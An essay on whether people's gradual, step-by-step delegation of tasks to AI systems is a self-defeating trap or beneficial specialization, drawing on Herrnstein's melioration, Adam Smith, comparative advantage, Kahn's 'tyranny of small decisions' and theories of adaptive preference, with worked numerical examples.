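# When growing delegation to AI is a trap and when it is good specialization

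## What a primrose path is and how specialization resembles it

Delegation means letting another person or a machine, the delegate, do a task or make a decision that you could handle yourself. People delegate to accountants, spouses and the calculators on their phones. Since about 2022, very large numbers of people have also delegated to AI systems, which draft letters, write code, summarize reports and give advice. Most of this happens one task at a time. Someone asks a chatbot to fix an awkward email, likes the result, and asks again the next day. A year later she may be handing over nearly all of her writing, though she never considered whether to do that. Cumulative delegation is the total that builds up through many small steps like these, none of which was a decision about the total.

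Some people see growing delegation to AI as a trap, in which every step looks sensible but the person ends up worse off than if she had stopped earlier or never started. Others see it as specialization, in which people give up some tasks so they can do fewer things better, and rely on exchange for the rest. For example, hardly anyone in a rich country grows their own wheat or minds relying on others for it.

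*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation more strictly than most people do. In its sense, a delegator also assigns authority and responsibility, and keeps checking how the work is going. A lot of everyday chatbot use would barely qualify. The looser sense of handing over a task is more useful here, because a habit can build up whether or not anyone has settled who is responsible for the result. But the paper is right that somebody still has to explain what is wanted and check what comes back. So the return on delegating is what a person gets from handing over a task, minus the work of briefing and checking. The return on doing it oneself is what she gets from doing the task unaided, given her present skill. Both can change as she delegates more, and the dispute is about how they change.

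### Choosing whatever pays best now

The Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein spent much of his career studying how pigeons, rats and people divide their time between options. He kept finding a pattern called melioration, which means choosing whatever is most rewarding now without counting how that choice changes the rewards of later ones. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) explains it with a man who eats only hamburger and caviar, both free. Hamburger tastes the same to him however much he has eaten lately, but he tires of caviar quickly. If he meliorates, he eats caviar whenever it would taste even slightly better than hamburger that night, until it no longer tastes better. A maximizer, who counts all the effects of a choice, would ration the caviar, passing it up on many nights when he would enjoy it more than hamburger.

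What the caviar eater overlooks is an internality. Economists call it an externality when a choice affects someone else and the chooser ignores the effect, as when a factory owner disregards the smoke drifting over the neighbours. An internality is the equivalent within one life: an effect of a person's choice on that person's own later returns which the person leaves out of account. It is negative when it lowers them. (Someone who knows about the effect and allows for it bears a cost, but there is no internality.)

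Herrnstein and colleagues distinguish cognitive from motivational reasons why a person might leave an effect on himself out of a decision. The man may not know that he will enjoy caviar less if he eats it often, or he may know it and fail to work out what follows. Or he may understand all this and still want caviar tonight. Melioration also takes much less work than maximizing, because a person needs to know only how rewarding each option is at the moment. To maximize, she also has to know that the internality exists and how large it is, and then find the mix of options that does best over the long run.

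A tennis riddle in Herrnstein's *Rational Choice Theory* (1990) shows that a person can follow a primrose path without weakness of will. A player whose opponent has come to the net can lob or hit a passing shot. Both work better as a surprise, especially the lob. In Herrnstein's made-up numbers, an unexpected lob wins the point nine times in ten and a fully expected one only once in ten, while an unexpected passing shot wins four times in ten and a fully expected one three times in ten. Almost everyone he asked proposed to use whichever shot was working better and to switch when the other overtook it. A player who does that ends up lobbing about two thirds of the time and wins roughly 37 percent of these points. If she lobbed about 40 percent of the time, she would win roughly 44 percent. But at that better mix a lob still wins more often than a passing shot, so she has to keep turning down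 the shot that looks better.

None of this makes melioration a foolish rule in general. Where past choices have no effect on present returns, a meliorator and a maximizer do exactly the same thing, as Herrnstein and colleagues point out. The trouble comes with choices that people make over and over and that feed back on each other. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, give exercise, saving, leisure and the working hours of freelancers as examples, and hold that people can go wrong in such matters reliably, by the standard of their own preferences. Nobody else's idea of a good life has to come into it. At no single moment, Herrnstein observed, does anyone choose to become a glutton or an alcoholic; many minor choices, most of them hardly blameworthy, add up to it. (The economist Alfred Kahn wrote of a "tyranny of small decisions" in markets.)

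A primrose path is a series of choices, each better than the alternative at the time, that leaves the chooser with a lower payoff than they could have had. The phrase comes from Shakespeare, and writers on addiction adopted it to describe gradually falling into a habit that nobody would have chosen if they had been deciding on the whole habit at once.

### A trap in numbers

Take an analyst who writes many short reports of much the same kind. She can write each one herself or have an AI system write it. Let x be the share of her recent reports that she delegated. Suppose the return on delegating is 10 − 6x, in whatever units she values her work. It falls as x rises because she gets out of practice: her instructions become vaguer and she misses more of the errors. The return on doing it herself is 6 − 2x, which also falls, though less steeply. To get her average payoff at a steady mix, multiply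 each return by its share of the reports:

x(10 − 6x) + (1 − x)(6 − 2x) = 6 + 2x − 4x²

| Share delegated (x) | Return on delegating | Return on doing it herself | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Delegating a report brings a higher return than doing it herself at every x below 1, so if she always chooses the higher return, she ends at x = 1, with an average of 4. She started with 6 and could have had 6.25 by stopping at x = 0.25, with a quarter of the reports delegated. Stopping there is hard because a delegated report then brings 8.5 and one of her own brings 5.5, so she would have to turn down a gain of 3 on three out of every four reports.

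She also gets little warning. If her skill depends on her last hundred reports, delegating one more lowers the return on delegating by 0.06 and the return on her own work by 0.02, which she will hardly notice next to a gain of 3. (The size of the internality is the sum of these small losses over all the later reports.) Going back is unattractive for the same reason. At x = 0.75, doing a report herself brings her 4.5 today instead of 5.5, and she sees the benefit only after she has taken back many reports.

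If her employer banned AI for these reports, her average would eventually climb back from 4 to 6. Herrnstein thought it typical of addiction that a person gains simply by losing an option. A ban is still not the best remedy, because her best mix includes some delegation.

The averages in the table describe a settled habit and leave out what the analyst earns on the way there, which can be a lot. Suppose she starts from x = 0 and delegates everything from then on. Over the first hundred reports she collects about 700 units, against 600 if she had carried on alone. After that she gets 4 a report instead of 6, so her lead is gone about fifty reports later. That is still a good deal for someone about to change jobs. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models this trade-off in AI use at work. A worker in the model who foresees the loss of skill may still choose a path that ends in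 lower output, because the gains come early and the losses late. Over her whole career, that worker is never worse off than without AI, since she could always have chosen not to use it. Lower output at the end therefore doesn't prove that someone made a mistake. The analyst is on a primrose path because she never counted the later losses and will be writing reports for long enough to incur them.

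The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that briefing and checking get worse without practice. A study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives some reason to believe this. It looked at how Anthropic's own staff use AI and found that some worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and critique code. But this finding is only about their worries and doesn't show that anyone's checking got worse.

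*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) starts from the other half of the story, that people let current results decide how much they delegate. In its model, skill grows with practice and decays without it. The learner delegates more whenever the AI's work is currently better than her own and less whenever it is worse, which is effectively melioration. If the share of delegated tasks stays fixed, her skill settles at a single level. If the share follows current results, she ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation, and a small difference in her initial skill or reliance can decide which. The table has only one end point because delegating gives the better current result at every step. Huang and Vishnoi attribute the danger to the way reliance and skill affect each other, not to AI help itself. Their comparison with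 life without AI should be discounted a little, because the unaided learner in the model eventually becomes perfect and so outperforms any imperfect AI, while real people level off well before that.

### The same steps toward a good end

A family that grows its own food starts buying bread one year, because the baker's is better and baking takes all morning. Later they stop keeping hens. They cut the vegetable plot down to some herbs, then replace it with a lawn, and the children never learn when to plant beans. The family now depends entirely on farmers, hauliers and shopkeepers they have never met. They never decided together to do this, but they eat better than they ever did.

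The analyst's arithmetic applies to the family with one change. Let x be the share of their food that they buy. The return on growing food is still 6 − 2x, since gardeners get rusty too, but the return on buying it stays at 10, because a grocer's food does not get worse when his customers forget how to grow their own. The average payoff is then 6 + 2x + 2x², which rises steadily from 6 at x = 0 to 10 at x = 1. The family meliorates just as the analyst does, but this time melioration leads them to the highest average payoff, which they get by buying all their food.

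The family and the analyst start with the same payoffs, 10 for delegating and 6 for doing the work themselves, and both lose the same amount of skill, from 6 down to 4. Once the family buys all its food, it would lose 6 units by growing a meal's worth itself, while the analyst at x = 1 could take back a report and lose nothing. Anyone who measured dependence by the immediate loss from doing without the delegate would conclude that the family was the one in trouble.

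Traps and good specializations have these features in common:

- The steps are small. Each concerns one loaf or one report, and no single step changes much.
- Each step is sensible when the person takes it, in that it beats the alternative on the returns she then faces.
- A skill fades, and it fades because she is no longer using it.
- Nobody chose the end. The person chose every step, but at no point did she weigh the whole arrangement against the one she was leaving.

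Much of the worried writing about AI consists of pointing to these four features. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on the training of doctors, describes deskilling as a build-up of acts of delegation, each perhaps reasonable and even efficient, that together wear away the delegated skill. That may well be true of doctors, but it is also true of the family and their beans. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, grants that humans have long delegated thinking to notes, calculators, maps and other people, usually with good results. This is a passing remark, not based on a count of cases, but it is hard to dispute, and it means that a lost skill is not enough to show that delegation is a trap.

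Caosun and Aral classify uses of AI at work by their final outcome, and a worker can lose all her skill whether she ends up better or worse off. They give data entry as an example of full automation that leaves the worker better off and customer service scripting as an example that leaves her worse off, though they chose these as illustrations and did not measure them. In their model, the outcome of full automation depends on whether the AI alone produces more than the worker could have produced unaided at her full potential. The family passes a similar test, with 10 against 6, and the analyst fails it, with 4 against 6.

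We can read off the later returns in an invented example, but the analyst at her first delegated report and the family at their first loaf have only the 10 and the 6 to go on. They might also need to know whether each task they hand over lowers the return from later ones, whether they could take the work back if the delegate became worse or more expensive, and whether they will still be able to tell good work from bad. Which of these facts, if any, separates the trap from good specialization?

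## The objection that delegating to AI is only division of labor

An economist might think these questions make too much of very little. People have handed tasks to one another for thousands of years and lost countless skills by doing so, and hardly anyone wants the tasks back. On this view the family that stopped growing beans is the ordinary case, and the analyst is an exception that somebody made up. In full, the objection has four premises:

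1. Specialization made people far richer, though each of them lost the ability to support himself.
2. It came about by small steps, and nobody planned the result.
3. Dependence does no harm when the terms are good.
4. Delegating to AI is the same kind of process.

Therefore cumulative delegation is no cause for regret as such.

Because of the words "as such", someone who accepts the argument can still think that the analyst has delegated too much, or that a particular AI system is a poor delegate. But he has to say what went wrong, beyond pointing out that she depends heavily on the system or that the dependence grew gradually without her noticing.

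### Richer and more helpless

The classic evidence that specialization makes people richer is Adam Smith's pin factory. *Of The Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), describes a poorly equipped workshop where ten men split pin-making into about eighteen operations, from drawing out the wire to putting the finished pins into paper. Together they could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not make twenty a day, and perhaps not even one. Compared with twenty, 4,800 is a 240-fold gain.

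Smith attributed this to practice, to the time people save by not switching between jobs, and to machines, which he thought people were more likely to invent when they focused on one task all day. His figures for nails show how much practice can do. A blacksmith who was not used to making nails would make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, while boys who had never done any other work could make over 2,300. In his next chapter, *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, he added that differences in talent are much more a result of specialization than a cause of it. He supposed that a philosopher and a street porter were very much alike until the age of six or eight. If that is right, lost skills are part of how specialization works, and the boys were so good at making nails because they had learned nothing else.

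Smith was just as clear about how helpless this leaves everyone. A day-laborer's coarse woolen coat takes a shepherd, a wool-comber, a dyer, a spinner and a weaver, plus the sailors who bring the dyes and the miners and smelters who supply the metal for the shepherd's shears. Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958) makes the same point with a simpler object. In it, a pencil tells its own life story and declares that nobody on earth knows how to make one. Read published the essay through the Foundation for Economic Education to campaign for free markets, but one can accept his observation without accepting his politics.

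The economists Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, asked what stops specialization from going further still. Smith's answer was the size of the market. They thought that the cost of getting specialists to work together usually matters more. In their model, n people share out the tasks that go into one product. Output per person, B(n), rises with n because each person covers a narrower range and gets better at it. The cost of coordination per person, C(n), rises too, since bigger teams bring more shirking, more haggling and more misunderstandings. Each person ends up with

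y = B(n) − C(n)

and the best team size is the one at which the gain from an extra specialist just equals the extra cost. To take made-up numbers, let B be 10√n and C be n. Someone working alone then gets 9, a member of a team of 25 gets 25, and a member of a team of 100 gets nothing. Becker and Murphy used the model to explain why most pediatricians do not specialize in a single disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to take him to several doctors. Where a disease takes a great deal of knowledge to detect and treat, as with childhood cancer, specialists do appear.

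Briefing and checking an AI system are coordination costs in this sense. So a defender of the objection can accept that more delegation isn't always better, and say that a sensible person stops when the extra briefing and checking would outweigh the gain. But a person may not stop there. Becker and Murphy assume that real teams have the efficient size, which they consider a good approximation where markets are competitive. The analyst has no competitor to punish her for managing her own habits badly, and she kept delegating past her best mix.

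### Small steps that nobody planned

Smith wrote that the division of labor "is not originally the effect of any human wisdom" that foresaw the wealth it would bring. He thought it grew slowly out of people's habit of bartering. His example is a man in a tribe of hunters who is unusually good at making bows. He often swaps them for venison, finds he gets more this way than by hunting, and ends up making bows for a living.

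This man is a meliorator, and his hunting presumably gets worse. But he also gets better at making bows, so each day he spends making them increases what he gets from later days. He may never have thought about this internality, but ignoring it does him no harm because it favors the choice he was going to make anyway, whereas the analyst's internality works against her.

Smith made up the tribe, so his story is weak evidence about how specialization began. But the premise doesn't depend on the story. People can get pencils even though nobody decided which trades making one should require.

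### Depending on others on good terms

Smith observed that a person in a civilized society constantly needs the help of "great multitudes", though a whole life is hardly long enough to make a few friends. He can't count on kindness, but he doesn't need to, because the butcher, the brewer and the baker supply his dinner for their own gain. This kind of dependence is fairly safe because the baker needs customers too, and a customer who dislikes the bread can usually go to another shop.

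In *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) gives another reason not to mind delegation. He holds that human ability lies partly in networks of people, not only in individuals. He borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who could use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because botanists and gardeners could tell them apart. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem using results that he trusted but had not rederived. If ability belongs to the network, one person can lose a skill without necessarily weakening the network.

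The objection may even be stronger. Appiah points out that spreadsheets let accountants spend less time adding up columns and more on tax strategy and risk. He also thinks the useful comparison is between people who use AI and people who don't, rather than between humans and machines. Doctors who have become slightly worse at finding polyps unaided can still find more of them with AI. He considers most de-skilling benign, except for what he calls constitutive de-skilling, the loss of capacities such as judgment and empathy.

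Appiah is also concerned about reserve skills, which people seldom need but someone has to maintain in case the usual arrangement fails. Not everyone has to have them. The Naval Academy, worried that an enemy might jam GPS, brought back basic training in navigating by the stars, and Appiah suggests that a few proficient sailors may be enough for a fleet. The example shows that a network can keep a skill alive, but the academy had neglected the training for years, and restoring it took a deliberate decision. People who each choose whatever work currently pays best have little reason to maintain a skill that is almost never needed.

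### Trading with a delegate that is better at everything

The argument so far has assumed that the delegate needs something in return, but an AI system might be better than its user at everything. Economists answer this case with comparative advantage, which David Ricardo worked out in 1817 for trade between countries. A party has a comparative advantage in whatever it can produce by giving up less of other things than its trading partner would. *Rethinking Comparative Advantage*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the usual modern analogy of an executive who types faster than the secretary. The executive should still leave the typing to the secretary, because typing takes time away from managing.

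Suppose a person can make 10 meals or 5 reports in a day, and an AI system (imagine that it also runs a kitchen) can make 100 meals or 200 reports. The system is ten times as good at cooking and forty times as good at writing. Each report costs the person 2 meals that she could have made instead. A report costs the system's owner only half a meal, but a meal costs him 2 reports. So she should cook, the system should write, and they should trade. Here is one day at a price of one report per meal, if she and the owner each want 5 meals and as many reports as they can get:

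| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 meals, 2.5 reports | 5 meals, 5 reports |
| Owner of the AI system | 5 meals, 190 reports | 5 meals, 195 reports |
| Total | 10 meals, 192.5 reports | 10 meals, 200 reports |

She cooks all day, keeps 5 of her 10 meals and swaps the other 5 for 5 reports, which doubles the number of reports she has. The owner now gives up 5 reports to get 5 meals, instead of the 10 reports it would have taken to make them. Both would gain at any exchange rate between half a meal and 2 meals per report.

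The example also shows how a skill can fade without leaving its owner worse off. If she cooks for a year and her writing declines until she could manage only 2 reports a day, she still finishes each day with 5 meals and 5 reports. But she would now trade as many as 5 meals for a report, when before she had no reason to trade more than 2. The premise has to say "when the terms are good" because her ability to write was part of what kept them good.

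Several writers have applied comparative advantage to AI, mainly to calm fears about jobs. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) compares people to a master weaver's apprentice, who wound bobbins all day even though the master could do it faster, because the master's time was worth more at the loom. With AI, the scarce resource is computing power instead of the master's time. The economist David Deming, dean of Harvard College, argued on his podcast in 2026 that human work would not disappear even if machines were better than people at everything. *On comparative advantage and AGI* discusses a tool that Seb Krier of DeepMind built to show these gains from trade. Krier granted that the gains are not enough to ensure that people do well, and the Econlib article acknowledges that the theory does not determine how the gains are divided.

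According to the theory of comparative advantage, someone deciding how much to delegate should keep cooking, even though the system cooks ten times as fast. As long as computing power is scarce, the theory supports handing over some tasks and keeping others, but it is a poor argument for handing over everything.

### The objection applied to chatbots

The blogger Andy Masley gives the fullest version of this objection for chatbots in *The lump of cognition fallacy*. The fallacy, named by Louis Anslow, is the belief that there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, so that whatever a chatbot thinks through leaves less for its user. Masley replies that thinking usually creates more to think about. Someone who watches a film has let other people invent the story, write the music and design the sets, but may come away with far more to think about than if she had made up a story herself. Masley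 uses chatbots as research assistants to find sources, which he then reads and checks. He argues that human research assistants don't make their employers stupid, and he sees no reason why chatbots used this way would.

This argument is a good answer to people who think using a chatbot is always lazy, but it shows only that delegating can leave a person with more to think about. Whether it does depends on how she uses the time she saves. Smith's nail-makers became very good at making nails, and Appiah's accountants moved on to tax strategy. Someone who delegates her writing and takes up nothing in its place may enjoy the free time, but she has given up one task without getting better at another, which is only half of specialization.

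Masley's list of things not to outsource includes work that builds knowledge you will need later (such as homework), experiences that are valuable in themselves, and very important problems where you don't fully trust the delegate. He thinks the same limits apply to outsourcing labor. So in his version of premise 4, delegating to AI resembles ordinary division of labor partly because both can go wrong in much the same cases.

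Even people who worry about AI accept part of the objection. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI as an extension of the mind, grants that earlier tools often led people to reorganize and specialize their mental work without any decline. It attributes the risk to unstructured delegation, not to deskilling as such. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract, finds nothing wrong with relying on a pocket calculator or a robot vacuum cleaner, and argues for protecting only the skills it calls fundamental.

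*Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* is a personal essay by someone who made some two hundred small decisions to let an assistant decide. Each was correct, but the writer found that together they added up to a transfer of decision-making the writer had never agreed to. The writer says of the division-of-labor objection, "I mostly buy this", and guesses that there is maybe a 40 percent chance that such habits build up into meaningful long-term disempowerment. The writer's two remaining doubts are more useful than that guess, and both concern premise 4. The first is that a general assistant can take over deciding what to do, whereas a map takes over only navigation. The second is that a good assistant rarely fails as obviously as a bad map, which you learn not to trust after it lands you in the wrong town.

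### Smith's worry about the pin-maker

Smith gave a much darker picture of the pin makers in *Education of Workers*, a passage from a later book of *The Wealth of Nations*. He thought that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations never has to think his way out of a difficulty, so he loses the habit of thinking and becomes about as "stupid and ignorant" as a human being can. He can no longer judge many of the ordinary duties of private life, let alone the interests of his country. Smith expected this to happen to most working people unless the government acted to prevent it.

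The pin-maker was harmed by the work left to him once other people did everything else, not by relying on the baker for bread. People of rank and fortune relied on others at least as much, but Smith thought their minds stayed active because their work was complicated and they had leisure to study. By this reasoning, someone who gives an AI system the drudgery and keeps the difficult thinking has little to fear, while someone who gives it the thinking and spends the day clicking "approve" is much closer to the pin-maker.

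In *AI and the Return of Architectonic Labor*, published in Religion & Liberty Online, Thomas Dias thinks AI could take over repetitive office work and let ordinary people plan and direct whole projects, as family farmers once did. He cites a study in which 24 of 33 industrial engineering students with little web development experience built a working survey app with AI help in a few hours. This shows that the students could produce an app, but not that they got better at judging one. Dias himself notes that such apps often have structural problems that people who have never coded cannot see.

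Smith's remedy was a small school in every parish that laborers could afford for their children. The public would pay only part of the master's wages, so that he would not neglect his work. The children would learn to read, write and do accounts, along with some geometry and mechanics in place of Latin. Those who did well would win small prizes, and everyone would have to pass an examination before setting up in a trade in town. How much of this he wanted the state to provide is disputed, and *Adam Smith on Public Provision of Education* interprets his argument as weighing against public provision. He wanted to keep the division of labor, rather than have workers go back to making whole pins, and to make up for the damage outside working hours.

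Smith also thought the damage would deserve attention even if the state gained nothing from repairing it. A pin-maker with steady wages and cheap bread has good terms in the shopkeeper's sense, but Smith still considered him badly harmed. The premise about good terms is therefore true only if the phrase covers what the arrangement does to the person, as well as the price and quality of what he gets.

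### What the objection proves

Even with that amendment, the objection still matters because its counterexamples show that an outcome isn't regrettable just because nobody chose it or because someone lost a skill. Nobody chose the worldwide arrangement that supplies people's pencils, and the family lost a skill in the case of its beans, but hardly anyone regrets either outcome. Combining the two complaints doesn't help, since both apply to the family.

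Both features may still matter. A lost skill could be part of what makes some outcomes bad, as it was for the analyst. The objection also depends on premise 4, that delegating to AI is the same kind of process. Small steps and fading skills aren't enough to establish that premise, because the analyst's trap has them too. It still has to be tested by looking for differences that would give someone a reason for regret.

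## What makes an outcome that nobody chose regrettable

The family that stopped growing beans and the analyst who stopped writing reports both reached an outcome they never chose. Anyone who thinks only the analyst has something to regret needs a standard that separates the two cases. A natural standard is whether people would have wanted the whole outcome if asked in advance.

### Whether people would have voted for it

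Alfred Kahn applied this standard to the loss of a passenger railway in his 1966 essay on the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* retells the story. The train to Ithaca, New York, was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to get there in all weather. People drove, flew or took the bus when they could, and took the train only when they couldn't. That didn't bring in enough money, so the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay. None of them had chosen foolishly on any particular day, but they were choosing how to make one trip, while the railway had to decide whether to run trains at all. Kahn argued that the small choices of a hundred people can add up, through the market, to a large result that the same hundred people would have voted against.

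Kahn also suggested a way to put a figure on this. Each traveler asks himself how much he would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the train. If that is more than he spent, his spending understated what the train was worth to him. Part of the difference is option value, since even a committed driver benefits from having a train to fall back on when it snows. Kahn concluded that he himself would have pledged more than he spent. This doesn't prove that the line should have stayed open, because it is one man's introspection and the pledges would also have had to cover the cost of running the train.

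The vote gives sensible answers in both invented cases. The analyst would have voted no if she had known on her first day that she would end up delegating every report and getting 4 from each instead of 6. The family would have voted for the grocer.

Cars are a harder case. In Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a summary of Kahn's essay, a being from outer space arrives before the age of the car and offers everyone the power of 200 horses. In return, people must accept 40,000 deaths a year, global warming, decaying inner cities, endless commuting and sprawl. Perhaps they would vote to refuse. But the offer lists the harms one by one and leaves out benefits such as ambulances. A vote is also good evidence only if the voters know what both outcomes are like, and these voters have never driven anywhere. A farming household in 1800 might well have voted against a future in which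 their descendants couldn't feed themselves for a week without shops, and most of those descendants would think the household had voted wrongly.

They also need to be able to choose from all the options. If the analyst can vote only for delegating everything or nothing, she will choose nothing and miss the better mix in between. Living Economics applies the same requirement to transport, where consumers would need to see all the feasible alternatives together.

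People's choices at the end of the process are a poor substitute for such a vote. As trains lose passengers, they lose investment and good managers, so driving becomes the better choice even for people stuck in traffic. These people may keep preferring the car while both driving and train travel get worse. Likewise, the analyst prefers delegating throughout the decline, while both of her returns fall.

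### Drifting into a big decision

Perhaps an outcome that nobody chose is regrettable simply because people never voted on it. On this view, they have a complaint about how it came about, whether it is good or bad.

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways people make life-changing decisions (opting, converting and drifting) by what the person is aware of at the time. Someone who opts knows that she is choosing between real alternatives, and that her choice will change what she believes and wants and will be more or less impossible to undo. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the throne to marry. A convert also knows that his life is about to change, but he doesn't experience this as a choice because he feels he has no alternative. Someone who drifts knows that she is making decisions but doesn't see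 at any point that they are big. She can tell only afterwards that a series of small steps determined the course of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can end up locked into a marriage or a career this way without ever having definitely decided on it.

Cumulative delegation that changes a person's life is usually drifting. But drifting can't be what makes it regrettable, because people also drift into happy marriages.

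Small steps are even a good way to make big decisions. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that someone who can't face a huge choice should break it into smaller ones that she can reverse. A couple might live together before marrying, and a professor with a job offer from a country she has never seen might teach there for a term first. An analyst who hands one report a week to an AI as a trial is doing the same thing. Her first ten weeks may look exactly like those of an analyst who is drifting into delegation, but she knows what she is trying to find out and means to look at the result before going further.

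When an informed observer would see that someone is drifting into a big decision, Ullmann-Margalit thinks the person may be deceiving herself by ignoring the signs. That would be a reason to blame her for how she decided, but we still wouldn't know whether she ended up worse off.

Drifting makes a bad outcome harder to notice. According to Ullmann-Margalit, someone who opts keeps the rejected life in mind and may judge the chosen one against it. Edward VIII could compare his life with the reign he had given up. Someone who drifts never rejected anything, so she has no such comparison to make. After five years of delegating, the analyst has no clear picture of the writer she would otherwise have become, so if she feels no regret, that is only weak evidence that she has nothing to regret.

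### Whether anyone could have known better

Economists have long argued about outcomes that nobody chose, under the name of path dependence. A process is path dependent when earlier choices affect which choices are available later. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) distinguish three very different degrees of path dependence and complain that people use the same term for all of them. They illustrate the degrees with different possible stories about how the VHS video recorder format beat its rival, Beta. The last column of the table adds the analyst.

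| Degree | What happened | Video recorders | Delegating reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The path is costly to leave, but it is as good as any other | VHS and Beta were equally good, and VHS won by chance | She gets used to one of two equally good AI systems |
| Second | Another path was better, but nobody could have known it at the time | Beta later turned out better in ways that nobody foresaw | The system gets much worse for reasons nobody could have predicted |
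| Third | Another path was better, and someone knew this or could have found out | Most buyers preferred Beta, but each was unaware that the others did too | Her skill fades, and a look at her own recent work would have shown it |

First-degree path dependence does no harm. In second-degree path dependence, the outcome is regrettable, but nobody made a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis call regret in such cases "naive", which seems too harsh. If the system suddenly declines after the analyst has lost her skill, she can reasonably wish she had kept it up, but she has no reason to blame herself if she couldn't have foreseen the risk. She couldn't have known that this system would decline that year, but if she knew that systems sometimes do, she could have allowed for it.

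The trap in the table of reports can be of the third degree. The analyst could have written a report unaided every few months and compared it with her old ones, or counted the errors she missed. She also didn't need anyone else's agreement, whereas a commuter in Ithaca couldn't save the train by riding it alone, and a Beta enthusiast couldn't make his neighbors buy Beta. She only had to get herself to act differently on enough days, though that can be hard.

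Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that third-degree cases are common in markets. If people can know about a better path and can reach it, whoever would gain from the move has a reason to pay for it. In one example they discuss, firms choose between two towns, each of which becomes more profitable as more firms arrive. Town A is better for the first firm, while town B would be better once many had come. If each firm considers only what it would earn on arrival, they all go to A. But the owner of B's land can subsidize the first arrivals and recover the money through higher rents from later ones. B's landowner can afford bigger subsidies than A's, because there is more to gain in B.

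Sony's Beta video recorders had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. But buyers wanted longer recordings, and when RCA started selling a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, VHS overtook Beta within months. By 1983 Beta had 12 percent of the world market. So Sony's early lead didn't trap buyers in Beta, and the popular belief that the worse format won seems to be false.

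In one respect, a single person should do even better than a market. All the later returns are hers, as if one landowner held both towns, so she has every reason to take them into account. But she may still fail to do so. Liebowitz and Margolis think a market would get stuck on a worse path only under very restrictive conditions: the buyers would have to know almost nothing beyond the payoff to the next buyer, and no better-informed party could step in. The first condition fairly describes melioration, which Herrnstein found to be an ordinary habit.

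On the second condition, it isn't obvious who would step in for the analyst. Her employer might, if he noticed, but the company that sells her the AI system may earn more if she uses it more. Her future self would gain the most but can't pay her to change now. Gyms and automatic savings plans show that people sometimes buy protection against their own habits, so the doubt still has some force where the losses are large and easy to see, but the analyst loses only a few hundredths of a unit at each step.

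They also narrow what counts as an avoidable mistake by subtracting the effort of finding and reaching a better path from its benefit. The analyst's best mix beats doing without AI by only 0.25 a report. If finding that mix and sticking to it takes more attention and record-keeping than this gain is worth, then missing it isn't a mistake. Ending at 4 is a mistake, because a simple rule against using AI would have given her 6.

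### When the person no longer minds

So far the analyst has agreed that 6 is better than 4, but after ten years she might disagree. She may say that she never much liked writing, that editing suits her better, and that she wouldn't want her old job back.

Ullmann-Margalit tells a story about this problem in a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of her essay. A man hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child and did become boring, but he was happy. Before the birth he didn't want to acquire his friends' preferences, but afterwards he had them and approved of having them. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly by asking who is asking it, and on whose behalf anyone could answer it.

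We can't judge whether a change is regrettable by always deferring to what the person wanted before it, or always to what they want after it. A ten-year-old may dread an adult life without toys, but that is no reason to pity the adult. And if we always deferred to the later wants, any drift would be fine as long as it lasted long enough to change what the person wanted.

The political theorist Jon Elster addressed this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive because they adjust to what is possible without the person intending or noticing it. He distinguished them from preferences that people change on purpose, as a Stoic might, and from those they change because they have learned something. A rough way to tell adaptation from learning is to make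 the lost option available again. If the fox could reach the grapes, he would probably want them, whereas someone who had tried them and found them sour would still leave them.

The analyst may prefer editing only because she has lost her skill at writing, like a fox who decides the grapes are sour once it can no longer jump high enough to reach them. To find out, we would have to restore her skill and see whether she still delegated everything. An afternoon of writing wouldn't be enough, because she might mistake the unpleasantness of being out of practice for a dislike of writing. The family's preference for buying food would be easier to test, because many people already have the skill and land to grow vegetables, and they still buy nearly all their food.

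But a preference can be reasonable and still be a bad guide to whether the original choice was right. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines the common habit of deciding to do something because one will be glad of it later. This often works, as when someone makes herself study instead of going out. It fails for a teenage girl considering having a baby now. If she has the baby, she will love it and be glad she didn't wait, because waiting would have meant that this child never existed. Her gladness would be entirely reasonable, but it doesn't show that she should have a baby at fourteen. It would come from her attachment to a particular child, and she has no such attachment before the child exists.

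Unlike the fox, the girl isn't fooling herself, and the analyst may not be either. Perhaps the analyst met her closest friends on the editing team she joined after she stopped writing, and is glad about everything that led her to them. Those friendships give her good reason to be glad, but they don't give a new analyst a reason to make the same choices.

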